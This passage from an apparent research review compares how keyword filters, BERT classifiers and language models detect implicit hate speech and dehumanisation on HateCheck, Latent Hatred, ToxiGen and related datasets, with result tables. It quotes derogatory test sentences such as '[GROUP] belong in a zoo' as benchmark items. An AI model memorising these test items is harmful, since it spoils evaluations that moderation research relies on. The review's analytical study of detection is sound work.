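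The BERT classifiers scored lower on all five spelling tests than on implicit derogation. Without those tests, implicit derogation had the second-lowest score among the hateful tests for BERT A and Perspective, and the third-lowest for BERT B.

SiftNinja behaved much like a keyword filter. It caught half of the hateful sentences that used slurs and none of the implicitly derogatory ones. It also flagged every reclaimed use of four of the five slurs tested, in which members of a group use the slur about themselves without hostility.

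The results on harmless sentences affect how the other scores should be interpreted. The table below shows how often three of the systems flagged four kinds of sentences as hateful. Only the sentences in the third row are actually hateful.

| Kind of sentence | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mentions of a group ("I live with two [GROUP]") | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% |
| Praise of a group ("[GROUP] are great") | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
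| Implicit derogation | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% |
| Negated hate | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% |

BERT A flagged neutral mentions of a group more often than it flagged implicit derogation. Its 71.4% recall is therefore not evidence that it detected implied insults, because it could have been reacting to the group's name. Perspective distinguished implicit derogation from neutral mentions much better, but it flagged nearly half of the compliments and was more likely to flag "No [GROUP] deserves to die" than the zoo sentence.

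### The same sentences given to language models

Results changed sharply in 2023, when *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the HateCheck suite. The prompt defined hate speech much as HateCheck does and asked for a yes or a no.

The model flagged 136 of the 140 sentences containing implicit derogation (97.1%), 99.3% of the slurs and all of the explicit dehumanisation. Its score on implicit derogation was the lowest of the 18 tests of hateful content in English. It made far more mistakes on counter-speech, wrongly flagging 59% of the sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

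Das and colleagues also used *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten more languages. Recall on implicit derogation ranged from 89.0% in Arabic to 98.6% in Hindi. In seven of the ten languages, the model did worse on slurs than on implicit derogation. Part of the reason is that it sometimes gave no verdict on slur sentences, including 11% of those in Arabic and 10% of those in Hindi. Implied comparisons seem to have stayed easier to recognise in translation than slurs, which differ in every language.

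The model flagged 99.6% of sentences in which an emoji replaced the insult, such as "[GROUP] are nothing but" followed by a rat emoji. It flagged 98.9% of sentences with an open insult, such as "I find all [GROUP] disgusting", but only 63.9% of similar sentences that ended with a celebratory emoji.

Smaller models that anyone can download did worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL with many definitions in the prompt. Dragomir's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The next table compares these models' error rates with those of gpt-3.5-turbo. The 2025 figures are averages over all the definitions, and the 2026 figures are ranges over seven definitions.

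| Model and year of study | Implicit derogation missed | Slurs missed | Explicit dehumanisation missed | Quoting counter-speech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2025 | 4.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 93.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 2025 | 42.5% | 39.0% | 3.4% | 76.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, 2025 | 28.9% | 18.0% | 3.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, 2026 | 11–19% | 2–15% | Not reported | 66–97% |

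Mistral and Flan-T5 fit the usual claim best. Of the 18 kinds of hate, both models missed implicit derogation most often. Mistral missed more than four in ten of these sentences but hardly any of the explicitly dehumanising ones. This gap of 39 percentage points is wider than for any of the older classifiers. The scores don't show whether Mistral failed to infer the derogatory meaning or inferred it but applied a strict definition of hate speech.

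Llama 3 missed implicit derogation at least twice as often in Dragomir's tests as in those of Melis and colleagues, although the sentences come from the same suite and the model has the same name. The two studies used different prompts and definitions. A score like "95% on implicit derogation" therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, and a platform that writes its own prompt shouldn't expect to reproduce it.

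In Dragomir's results for Llama 3, recall ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on implicit derogation and from 0.85 to 0.98 on slurs. Recall was lower on implicit derogation than on slurs under all seven definitions, though twice by only one point. Accuracy on counter-speech that quotes hate ranged from 0.03 to 0.34. Llama 3 misclassified 355 sentences under every definition, and 195 of them were counter-speech. The six most common sentence types among the 355 were all harmless.

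Qwen's persistent errors were more mixed. It misclassified 228 sentences under all seven definitions of hate speech. Of these, 135 (59%) were counter-speech, but implicit derogation and slurs recurred among the rest. Qwen therefore missed some implicit hate whichever definition the prompt used.

The errors on counter-speech matter even to someone worried only about missed hate, because they are a reason to doubt that high recall on implicit derogation comes from interpreting what the sentences mean.

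None of these models is close to the strongest of December 2026. The largest in the table has about 8 billion parameters, apart from gpt-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The Mistral score in particular would be a poor guide to how a current frontier model handles the zoo sentence, because a commercial model from 2023 already missed only four sentences of this kind.

### What a definition in the prompt changes

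If some misses come from a narrow idea of hate speech, a better definition ought to reduce them. Melis and colleagues set out to test the effect of definitions systematically. They collected 20, from research papers, platforms, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements in three layers:

- Four elements are basic: a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link between the hostility and characteristics that the group is supposed to share. Without the link, the definition covers only offensive language.
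- Another four spell out the basic ones in more detail, for example by listing characteristics such as race and religion.
- The remaining six add something new: consequences for society, consequences for individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to law.

The researchers then built definitions from these elements, keeping the wording of each element fixed so that two prompts differed only in the elements they contained. They left out examples and laws. The element for implicit hate is the statement that hate speech can be indirect or coded language that uses irony, stereotypes or misinformation.

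Definitions helped some models and not others. On HateCheck, Llama 3 had its best macro F1, 84.8, with no definition. Mistral's score rose from 78.6 to 81.7 with a definition that included a list of characteristics, the consequences of hate speech and the sentence on implicit hate. Flan-T5's score rose from 72.2 to 76.3 when the definition described the target more fully, and adding more to the definition didn't raise it further.

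Melis and colleagues combined HateCheck's tests into larger categories to see the effect on different kinds of sentence. One category, labelled "indirect hate" in the next table, contains implicit derogation, hate phrased as a question, hate phrased as an opinion, and hate that refers back to a group named earlier in the sentence. "Misleading harmless sentences" are those that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and negated hate. The definition in the table includes both the list of characteristics and the sentence on implicit hate.

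| Model | Indirect hate missed, no definition | Indirect hate missed, with definition | Misleading harmless sentences flagged, no definition | Misleading harmless sentences flagged, with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.7% | 0.4% | 47.6% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8% | 15.7% | 34.8% | 28.4% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 14.1% | 13.0% | 58.2% | 49.4% |

Mistral improved on both measures. The basic definition alone had made it miss more indirect hate (21.3%), and the added elements more than reversed that increase. The added elements do not seem to have helped Flan-T5, since it missed only 11.8% of the indirect hate with a shorter definition that lacked them. Llama 3 already missed almost nothing, and although the added elements removed most of its remaining misses, it wrongly flagged two-thirds of the misleading harmless sentences.

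This is only weak evidence that a clearer policy stops models from missing implicit hate. The group of tests includes questions and opinions as well as implicit derogation, and these may account for part of Mistral's improvement. The added sentence mentions irony and stereotypes but not implied comparisons with animals, so a prompt that covered such comparisons might work better on the zoo sentence.

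Dragomir compared seven existing definitions, including versions of Meta's and Reddit's policies and an article of the Croatian Criminal Code. Llama 3's recall on implicit derogation was lowest, at 0.81, under a definition that required a statement to explicitly endorse harm, exclusion or negative judgement. This is expected if the model follows the definition. Results for individual sentences did not always fit this pattern. When the group was trans people, Llama 3 or Qwen misclassified "I care more about the dirt under my shoe than about [GROUP]" under several definitions, but classified it correctly under this restrictive one.

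The Croatian article had opposite effects on the two models. With it in the prompt, Qwen missed 469 of the 2,563 hateful sentences (18%), compared with 89 (3%) under the Reddit-inspired definition. With the Croatian article, Llama 3 missed only 53 hateful sentences but flagged 544 of the 1,165 harmless ones (47%).

Some of Qwen's 469 misses are probably correct applications of a narrow rule. The Croatian article is about public incitement to violence or hatred. "My dog is smarter than any [GROUP] could ever be" is contemptuous, but a lawyer could reasonably say that it is not incitement. Dragomir kept HateCheck's original gold labels under every definition, so a model that applied the law correctly to such a sentence would still have been marked wrong. Other misses are harder to excuse because they included open slurs.

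Another Delft bachelor's thesis, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), dealt with this problem by relabelling the sentences to fit each of six definitions. It tested smaller models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen 2.5 3B, on an extended version of HateCheck that also includes attacks on men and white people.

Adding a definition changed the models' classification of only 5% to 10% of the sentences and never raised F1 by more than 0.05. The main benefit was fewer false positives. With Reddit's policy in the prompt, Flan-T5's false positive rate fell by 15 percentage points. But when the prompt contained a Bulgarian law that doesn't protect people on grounds of gender or sexual orientation, Flan-T5 still flagged 54% of the sentences that fell outside the law.

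So these small models mostly applied the concept of hate speech they had learned in training, regardless of the prompt. If a moderator adds a line about implied insults to the policy, such a model's output may hardly change. Larger models probably follow instructions more closely, but neither thesis tested one.

### Swearing as a cue

Ye, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Profanity as a cue*, edited HateCheck sentences to test more directly how much detectors depend on individual words. They tested Perspective, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 12B and the guard model Llama Guard 3. They replaced the offensive word with a blank marker in some sentences and added a general swear word, aimed at nobody in particular, to the end of others.

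Adding a swear word to harmless sentences made all the models flag many more of them. The effect was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones, and Llama Guard 3 was affected least. Adding a swear word to hateful sentences made little difference to the language models, which had already flagged most of them. These models seem to rely little on swearing to detect hate, even though it causes them to raise more false alarms.

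When Ye and colleagues masked the offensive word in hateful sentences, recall fell for every system, most of all for Perspective. Some of that fall came from systems correctly classifying sentences that were no longer hateful. The hateful sentences with profanity seem to combine HateCheck's swearing test with its slur test, and a sentence like "You are just a [SLUR] to me" stops being hateful when the slur is masked. The researchers acknowledge that masking can change whether a sentence is hateful.

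A comparison on REACT, a multilingual dataset with separate labels for hate and profanity, avoids the editing problem. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B flagged 96% of the hateful sentences that contained profanity and 77% of those that didn't. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 81% and 57%, and Perspective 60% and 13%. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt raised Llama's figures to 95% and 84% and removed much of its difficulty with hate that contains no profanity.

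Hate without profanity is a wider category than implicit hate because it also includes explicit statements, such as that there is "no place" for gay people in a country. The figures support the view that systems detect hate less reliably when it contains no profanity, but they don't isolate the cases where a reader has to infer the insult.

### Replacing the templates with generated sentences

HateCheck's templates make comparison easy, but they are unlikely to pass for real posts because they are short and repetitive. They also use the same sentence for every group, whereas real prejudice varies with its target. Attacks on immigrants often mention crime, for instance, and attacks on trans people often mention mental illness.

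Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024), in *GPT-HATECHECK*, had GPT-3.5 write new sentences for the same purposes. They requested 40 messages for each combination of group and test, leaving out the spelling tests. They then filtered the messages with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another. For implicit derogation, a message had to be about the right group and contain derogation but no obscene language. This filter reduced 5,874 candidates to 4,731.

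The new sentences repeat each other less. Their perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text, also fell from 67 to 22. The researchers take this as a sign of more natural writing, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because one language model may well predict another's prose easily whether or not people write that way.

Crowd workers' judgements matched the intended label for 93% of the filtered messages about trans people or about no protected group. An expert judged that 89% also fitted the test they belonged to.

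Jin and colleagues then ran HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, on both suites. It did worse on the generated sentences than on the templates in ten of the 13 hateful tests, and better in only one. It had scored above 90% on most of HateCheck's explicit derogation tests but often missed the generated versions, so the templates had evidently made explicit dehumanisation look easier to detect than it was. One generated sentence that it missed described women as "nothing more than objects for men's pleasure", which dehumanises them without comparing them to animals or using an insult.

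GPT-HateCheck is much less useful for comparing explicit with implicit derogation, because the sentences GPT-3.5 generated for it don't clearly separate the two. One sentence for explicit dehumanisation calls trans people "nothing more than delusional attention seekers", and one for implicit derogation calls them "just confused individuals who are trying to seek attention". These mean almost the same thing, and by the definitions used here both are explicit negative trait attribution. Neither requires the kind of inference that the zoo sentence does.

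The generated sentences reveal differences between groups that the templates did not show. Perspective's accuracy on HateCheck's templates was close to 80% for every group. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) found that Perspective's recall on GPT-HateCheck ranged from 0.55 for disabled people to 0.97 for Black people.

### The limits of short, clear, public sentences

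HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and come with no conversation around them, so the suite can't show how well a system uses context.

Requiring clear gold labels also removed the sentences that people disagree about, most of which you would expect to be implicit derogation. Nearly everyone recognises the implicit hate that remains. A model that catches 97% of it may do much worse on the remark that "someone of your background" must find a task challenging. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general.

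The suite also has no test devoted to harmless sentences that resemble implicit derogation. It contrasts "I hate [GROUP]" with "I love [GROUP]", but has no set of sentences like "[GROUP] work in a zoo" or "[GROUP] who are sick should see a doctor, not a pharmacist". Without them, a model could score high on implicit derogation by flagging any odd remark about a group rather than by detecting implied contempt.

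Finally, the sentences and their labels have been freely available online for years, and developers train language models on text from the internet. A model may have been trained on "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" alongside the label "hateful". Melis and colleagues suspect something similar happened with Llama 3, because it did best on HateCheck without any definition of hate speech, though it could also have acquired a similar idea of hate speech from other sources. Flan-T5 was the only one of their three models that they could be sure hadn't been trained on HateCheck, and it missed 29% of the implicit derogation, compared with 5% for Llama 3. But Flan-T5 is also older and smaller, so its lower score may have nothing to do with exposure.

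New sentences would help show whether a model can infer that a group is being compared to animals. A model that flags "[GROUP] belong in a zoo" but passes "Has the zoo noticed that its [GROUP] are missing?" has probably learned only the phrase.

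## Results from labelled posts and machine-written statements

Real posts are less clear than HateCheck's sentences. They refer to recent news, reply to people the reader can't see, and sometimes have two plausible meanings. Language models score much lower on them than on the zoo sentence, but part of the drop comes from how researchers built the datasets and what they count as an error.

### Four collections of implicit hate

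For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets posted from 2015 to 2017 by the accounts of prominent American hate groups. To find implicit hate, they dropped tweets that an existing classifier rated offensive or that contained a word from two lists of profanity and hate terms. Three crowd workers then labelled each of about 19,000 tweets as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. All three agreed on the label for only 45.6% of these tweets.

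Trained research assistants sorted the 4,909 tweets that crowd workers had labelled implicit into six classes, rejecting 756 as not hateful. Some classes were small (inferiority had 241 tweets), so the researchers expanded the three smallest with tweets picked out by a classifier and with posts from two other datasets.

| Class in Latent Hatred | What it covers | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presenting the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,538 |
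| Incitement to violence | Displays of in-group power, praise for hate groups and their ideologies | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group with crime, terrorism or other bad traits; Holocaust denial | 1,133 |
| Inferiority language | Implying that one group is worth less than another, including comparisons with disease, insects or animals | 863 |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | 797 |
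| Threatening and intimidation | Threats, including threats to a group's rights | 666 |
| Other | | 80 |

Negative trait attribution falls mostly under stereotypes, and dehumanisation under inferiority, but both classes also include other content. ElSherief and colleagues illustrate inferiority language with a remark that it is no coincidence that the best places to live are majority white. This remark does not dehumanise anyone. The two largest classes, grievance and incitement, make up 44% of the posts and need not demean any group. A score for "implicit hate" on this dataset therefore measures implicit derogation only loosely.

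The Social Bias Inference Corpus is larger and more mixed. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) took its 44,671 posts from Reddit (mostly forums for offensive jokes), three earlier Twitter datasets, and extremist sites and banned forums. Three crowd workers judged whether each post was offensive and whether it targeted a group. If a post targeted a group, they wrote out the stereotype it implied. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

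Trait attribution thus appears in the corpus as free text, not as a class, and dehumanisation has no label. Most later studies use only the offensiveness label, which also covers insults to individuals, such as calling an acquaintance a moron. A good score on that label therefore partly reflects how well a model detects ordinary rudeness.

ToxiGen (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2022) contains about 274,000 short statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, all written by a language model. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) reports that more than 98% of the toxic statements are implicit. Crowd workers have rated fewer than 10,000 of the statements. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025)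 follow ToxiGen's own code, which adds two toxicity ratings and labels a statement hateful if the sum exceeds 5.5. Statements with sums just above and just below 5.5 therefore get opposite gold labels, even though people rated them almost the same.

In 2023, Ocampo and colleagues introduced a fourth collection, ISHate, in *An in-depth analysis of implicit and subtle hate speech messages*. None of the language-model studies discussed below uses it.

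### Sorting hate is a different task from finding it

The best-known recent scores on Latent Hatred come from Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*. In September 2025, they gave GPT-5-chat the definitions of the six classes and asked it to explain its reasoning and choose one. It scored a macro F1 of 0.58. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model they had trained on all the available examples, scored 0.67.

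Every tweet in this test was hateful and "harmless" was not an option, so the score of 0.58 does not indicate poor detection. If GPT-5-chat put a tweet under inferiority and the research assistants had put it under stereotypes, that counted as an error even though both labels mark the tweet as hateful.

Nghiem and colleagues ran a separate test in which the model chose between "not hate", "implicit hate" and "explicit hate". The table gives macro F1 for both tests, with and without 16 labelled examples of each class in the prompt.

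| Model | Six classes, no examples | Six classes, with examples | Three labels, no examples | Three labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Even the three-label score doesn't measure detection alone, because labelling an explicit tweet implicit also counts as an error. The difference between explicit and implicit hate is small in Latent Hatred, where the researchers had already filtered out tweets with listed hate words. GPT-5-chat's F1 of 0.51 could come from labelling hateful tweets harmless or from confusing explicit and implicit hate, and F1 alone doesn't show which.

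Examples helped three of the four models with the three labels but didn't help any of them with the six classes. GPT-5-chat's score on the six classes ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 depending on which examples the researchers drew.

Nghiem and colleagues' own method needs fewer labelled posts than ordinary training. A model writes an explanation for the correct label and one for each wrong label, and is then trained further to prefer explanations for the correct label. With up to 256 examples per class, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.60 on the six classes and 0.69 on the three labels, ahead of GPT-5-chat on both. This is probably because training taught the 8-billion-parameter model the annotators' habits, such as what they tend to call grievance, and not because it understands white nationalists better than GPT-5 does.

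An earlier model shows the difference between the two tasks more directly. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* reports a macro F1 of 0.70 for Gemini 2.0 Flash when the prompt asked whether a tweet was hate speech, and 0.26 when it asked for the class. F1 for the individual classes was as follows:

| Class | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Small classifier trained on the dataset |
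|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Inferiority | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Stereotyping | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Irony | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Threatening | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Incitement | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The classes that contain dehumanisation and trait attribution did not have the lowest scores. Gemini's 0.08 is probably due to its receiving only the class names, since few people would guess that "incitement" includes a tweet praising German nationalism. GPT-5-chat is a newer model and also received definitions, so its higher score doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

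### Explicit and implicit posts from the same source

A better way to test whether implicit hate is harder to detect is to keep the dataset, prompt and model the same and change only the kind of hate. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) did this with three small open models in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. The prompt defined hate speech, gave four examples and told the model to answer "no" if unsure. The last column below is calculated from the precision they report and the share of tweets each model flagged.

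| Model | Explicit hate flagged | Implicit hate flagged | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.9% | 87.7% | about 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.7% | 88.6% | about 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.5% | 68.6% | about 31% |

All three models missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate. The gap is 8 or 9 percentage points for Llama and Mistral and 20 for Qwen. Slurs can't account for much of it, because only 3.2% of the hateful posts in Latent Hatred contain profanity. The comparison is therefore mostly between hostility that the writer states and hostility that the reader has to infer.

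Llama and Mistral probably have the smaller gaps partly because they flag most tweets, including harmless ones. Qwen is more selective, and its misses are more informative. It failed to flag 31% of the implicit hate and 11% of the explicit hate.

Some of those misses may be errors in the gold labels. Later studies use a version of Latent Hatred with 21,480 tweets, about 7,100 of them labelled implicit. That is almost exactly the total of the 6,346 posts in the six classes and the 756 that the research assistants rejected. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the rejected tweets are still labelled "implicit hate". If they are, a model that always agreed with the research assistants would have a recall of about 89%, and the rejected tweets could explain at most about a third of Qwen's misses.

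Ghorbanpour and Fraser's main experiment tested models on long inputs. They mixed hateful and harmless sentences into numbered lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and asked for the numbers of the hateful ones. Recall fell as they added harmless sentences. The models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often picked the wrong ones, and they generally did best on sentences near the start. In lists of 1,500 tokens, explicit hate was still easier to detect than implicit hate.

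This matters to a platform that saves money by checking many posts in one prompt. It has little bearing on whether conversation helps a model interpret a post, because the researchers used unrelated sentences drawn at random.

### Too sensitive, or not sensitive enough

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can be over-sensitive to implicit hate. According to Cheremetiev and colleagues' summary of the problem, the models give too much weight to the mention of a sensitive group and so classify harmless speech as hateful. The results for Llama 3 and Mistral fit this account well, as do the errors on counter-speech in HateCheck.

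Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, made the opposite mistake on ToxiGen. Gajewska and colleagues tested it on 600 statements, 100 for each of six groups. With a plain prompt, it flagged 42% of the hateful statements and only 2% of the harmless ones. Adding examples raised recall to 51%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 59%, with a false positive rate of about 5%.

In their own method, one copy of the model acts as moderator, makes a first judgement and decides whether it needs advice. If it does, another copy plays a member of the targeted group, with background from Wikipedia articles about that group. The moderator then makes the final decision. Average recall rose to 75%, with a false positive rate of 3%.

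| Target of the statement | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Moderator without advice | Moderator with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75% | 82% | 64% | 80% |
| Asian people | 22% | 54% | 39% | 68% |
| Jewish people | 35% | 46% | 47% | 75% |
| Muslims | 33% | 56% | 33% | 79% |
| Women | 45% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| LGBTQ people | 43% | 59% | 0% | 77% |

The fourth column of this table is odd because the moderator on its own caught none of the hate against LGBTQ people, while the same model with a plain prompt caught 43%. Since the model can recognise such hate, the moderator's instructions must have made it very cautious, or perhaps the researchers counted "unsure" as "not hateful". Either way, advice looks more beneficial when compared with this moderator than with step-by-step reasoning. For statements about Black people, advice had no benefit over step-by-step reasoning,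 though with so few statements per group a difference of two points means nothing.

The range in the second column, from 22% to 75% for one model and one prompt, is more relevant to the question of difficulty. The target of an implicit insult can therefore matter as much as whether the insult is implicit. But the statements differ between groups, and those about Black people may be more blatant.

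Gemini 2.5 Flash differs on ToxiGen from the models that Zhang and colleagues criticised, but the harmless texts in ToxiGen are machine-written statements. Those in Latent Hatred are non-hateful tweets from hate groups' accounts, which are much easier to flag by mistake. Cheremetiev and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on ToxiGen, but only after training it on Latent Hatred. None of these studies gave both models the same prompt on both datasets, which would help to show how much of the change is due to the model. The newest model in any of them is GPT-5-chat, from 2025. Even *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, published in August 2026, relied on GPT-4 for its English results. The strongest models of December 2026 could do much better or err in either direction.

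### Supplying the missing background

If models miss implicit hate because they lack background knowledge, supplying it should help. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* tested this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write a neutral paragraph of background for each tweet in Latent Hatred. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, to avoid hinting at the correct label. A small trained classifier then received the tweet and the background.

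The best way of combining the two raised macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75. For the six classes and "other", macro F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.53. The score for inferiority also rose from 0.51 to 0.53, while stereotyping stayed at 0.57. An older approach, which looks up names in Wikipedia, lowered the scores. For a tweet about Donald Trump's applications for foreign workers' visas, it added an explanation that a trump is a playing card that outranks the others.

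Adding background also caused new errors. The classifier that saw only the tweets had correctly labelled 158 hateful posts that the best combination missed and 187 harmless posts that it flagged. One of the harmless posts warned people against becoming a "groyper", a member of an American white nationalist movement. The added paragraph described the movement's racism, and the classifier apparently treated that description as evidence that the post was hateful. In other cases, a calm paragraph of history made an openly hostile post look factual.

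Cheremetiev and colleagues found even less benefit from adding background. Background from a version of Llama 2 without safety training raised a classifier's macro F1 on Latent Hatred from 77.1 to 77.3 (out of 100). Replacing the classifier with Jasper, a larger and more recent model that they trained on the same tweets, raised the score to 81.7. A better language model may already contain much of the background that a smaller one needs to be given as text.

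These gains are small compared with the 16 points of recall that Gajewska and colleagues' method added to step-by-step reasoning. But their adviser supplied a point of view as well as facts, and gave the moderator a second chance to decide. They didn't test an adviser with the facts but no assigned identity, or one with an assigned identity but no facts, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

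These results concern general knowledge, not the conversation around a post, which Latent Hatred doesn't include. The same paper on context reviews earlier studies of other datasets, in which adding replies or news headlines raised F1 by two to six points in some cases and lowered it in others. In one of these studies, Menini and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the conversation before they labelled each post, and the share of posts labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. Missing context can therefore make the gold label wrong as well as the model's answer.

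### Where the low scores come from

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* distinguishes three kinds of post, which makes it possible to check how much missing information matters. "Shallow" posts need little outside information, "targeted" posts allude to a person, place or event, and "context-dependent" posts are ambiguous without their surroundings. In the paper's most elaborate method, GPT-4 builds up a written guide to inferring context and then uses it to judge each post. The next table gives that method's accuracy on all three kinds, with harmless posts included. The paper abbreviates the second dataset as LHd, which is evidently Latent Hatred.

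| Kind of post | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Targeted | 81.6% | 72.5% |
| Context-dependent | 80.9% | 68.1% |

On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the shallow posts were easier by seven or eight points, as expected. On Latent Hatred, the three kinds of post hardly differed. GPT-4 got nearly three in ten wrong even when annotators, or a classifier trained on their labels, had judged the meaning obvious, so missing information can't be the main reason for those errors.

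Labelling errors are a more likely reason, because a model that classifies a mislabelled post correctly is scored as wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* found a "substantial number" of doubtful labels in Latent Hatred. For example, a tweet reporting that more Israeli Jews are moving to Berlin is labelled "stereotypical", though it reads like a link to a news story. Cheremetiev and colleagues found hateful tweets labelled "not hate", including one about "brainwashing" white people to accept their destruction.

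Other posts have more than one reasonable reading. Gajewska and colleagues list two statements that their system missed. The first says that most of the people who work at cinema snack counters are [GROUP], and the second asks women why they are still fighting when they already have the vote. Gajewska and colleagues consider both hateful, the first because it reinforces a stereotype about who does menial work. I can see the argument, but a reader could take the first as a plain observation without misunderstanding the English. We can't tell from a model's score how often people disagree about such cases.

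Datasets also differ in what they count as hate. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained the E5 model on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where it reached a macro F1 of 86.7, but it scored only 58.7 on Latent Hatred. The training corpus is full of jokes and insults, while Latent Hatred contains tweets about white grievance. The loss is smaller for larger models and also depends on which dataset is used for training. When they trained NV-Embed, which has 7 billion parameters, on Latent Hatred, it scored 81.2 on that dataset and 77.0 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus. These results agree with the prediction that trained classifiers do worse on implicit hate from a new source. They don't test whether classifiers lose more on implicit than on explicit hate, because the study has no separate scores for explicit posts.

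These studies isolate the effect of finer classes better than any other possible reason for low scores. The same model's score on the same dataset fell from 0.70 to 0.26 when it had to name the class. The studies also show that general background knowledge adds only a few points for trained classifiers. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's comparison shows a real difference between explicit and implicit posts, at least for small models, though noisier labels on the implicit posts could account for part of it.

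Nobody has separated wrong labels from legitimate disagreement, which would require annotating the same posts again, preferably with the surrounding conversation. The studies also do not show whether a model that did not flag an implicitly derogatory post failed to infer the insult, or inferred it but did not classify it as hate speech.

Asking the model what the writer thinks of the group would help to tell the two apart, and its answers could be compared with existing human ones. Annotators wrote out the implied meaning of the group-directed posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus and of all 6,346 implicit posts in Latent Hatred. In 2019, Sap and colleagues trained GPT-2 to state the implied stereotype. It did this poorly, though it was fairly good at judging whether a post was offensive. Current models would probably be far better at stating the stereotype.

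## Studies of dehumanising language and metaphor

Explicit dehumanisation was among the easiest kinds of hate to flag in HateCheck, where gpt-3.5-turbo caught every such sentence in 2023. Studies devoted to dehumanisation report much lower scores, some no better than guessing. Much of the gap arises because most of these studies require a model to decide whether a text is dehumanising, rather than whether it is hateful, as in HateCheck. That question is narrower, and its answer is less settled.

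### Four models and 906 dehumanising entries

Saffari and colleagues built two test sets around all 906 entries labelled "dehumanization" in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset. The first adds 906 random entries from the same dataset, 492 harmless and 414 hateful. The second adds 906 entries with other hate labels: 652 for derogation, 209 for animosity, 36 for threatening language and nine for support for hateful entities. A model that detects hostility but can't distinguish dehumanisation from other kinds of hate should do fairly well on the first set and badly on the second.

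The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all well behind the models available in December 2026. Each received three prompts. The simplest told the model to list the groups targeted in the text and say whether the author dehumanised each one. Another gave five examples of dehumanising text and had the model answer "blatant", "subtle" or "none" for each group. The last also required an explanation. The prompts didn't define dehumanisation, so the answers depended on how each model interpreted the term and on any examples in the prompt.

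The researchers scored the three-way answers twice, first counting only "blatant" as a yes and then counting "subtle" as well. Including the simple prompt, each model received five scores on each test set.

On the mixed set, the best accuracy was 84.6% for Claude, 72.7% for Qwen, 67.4% for Mistral and 50.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. When the models had to distinguish dehumanisation from other hate, Claude reached 78.4% and Qwen 68.4%, both with examples in the prompt and only "blatant" counted as dehumanisation. These two models also scored above the rest when they had to explain those answers. The other 16 of the 20 scores in this comparison were between 48.8% and 58.1%, and guessing would give 50%.

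### Why an F1 of 67% can show no skill

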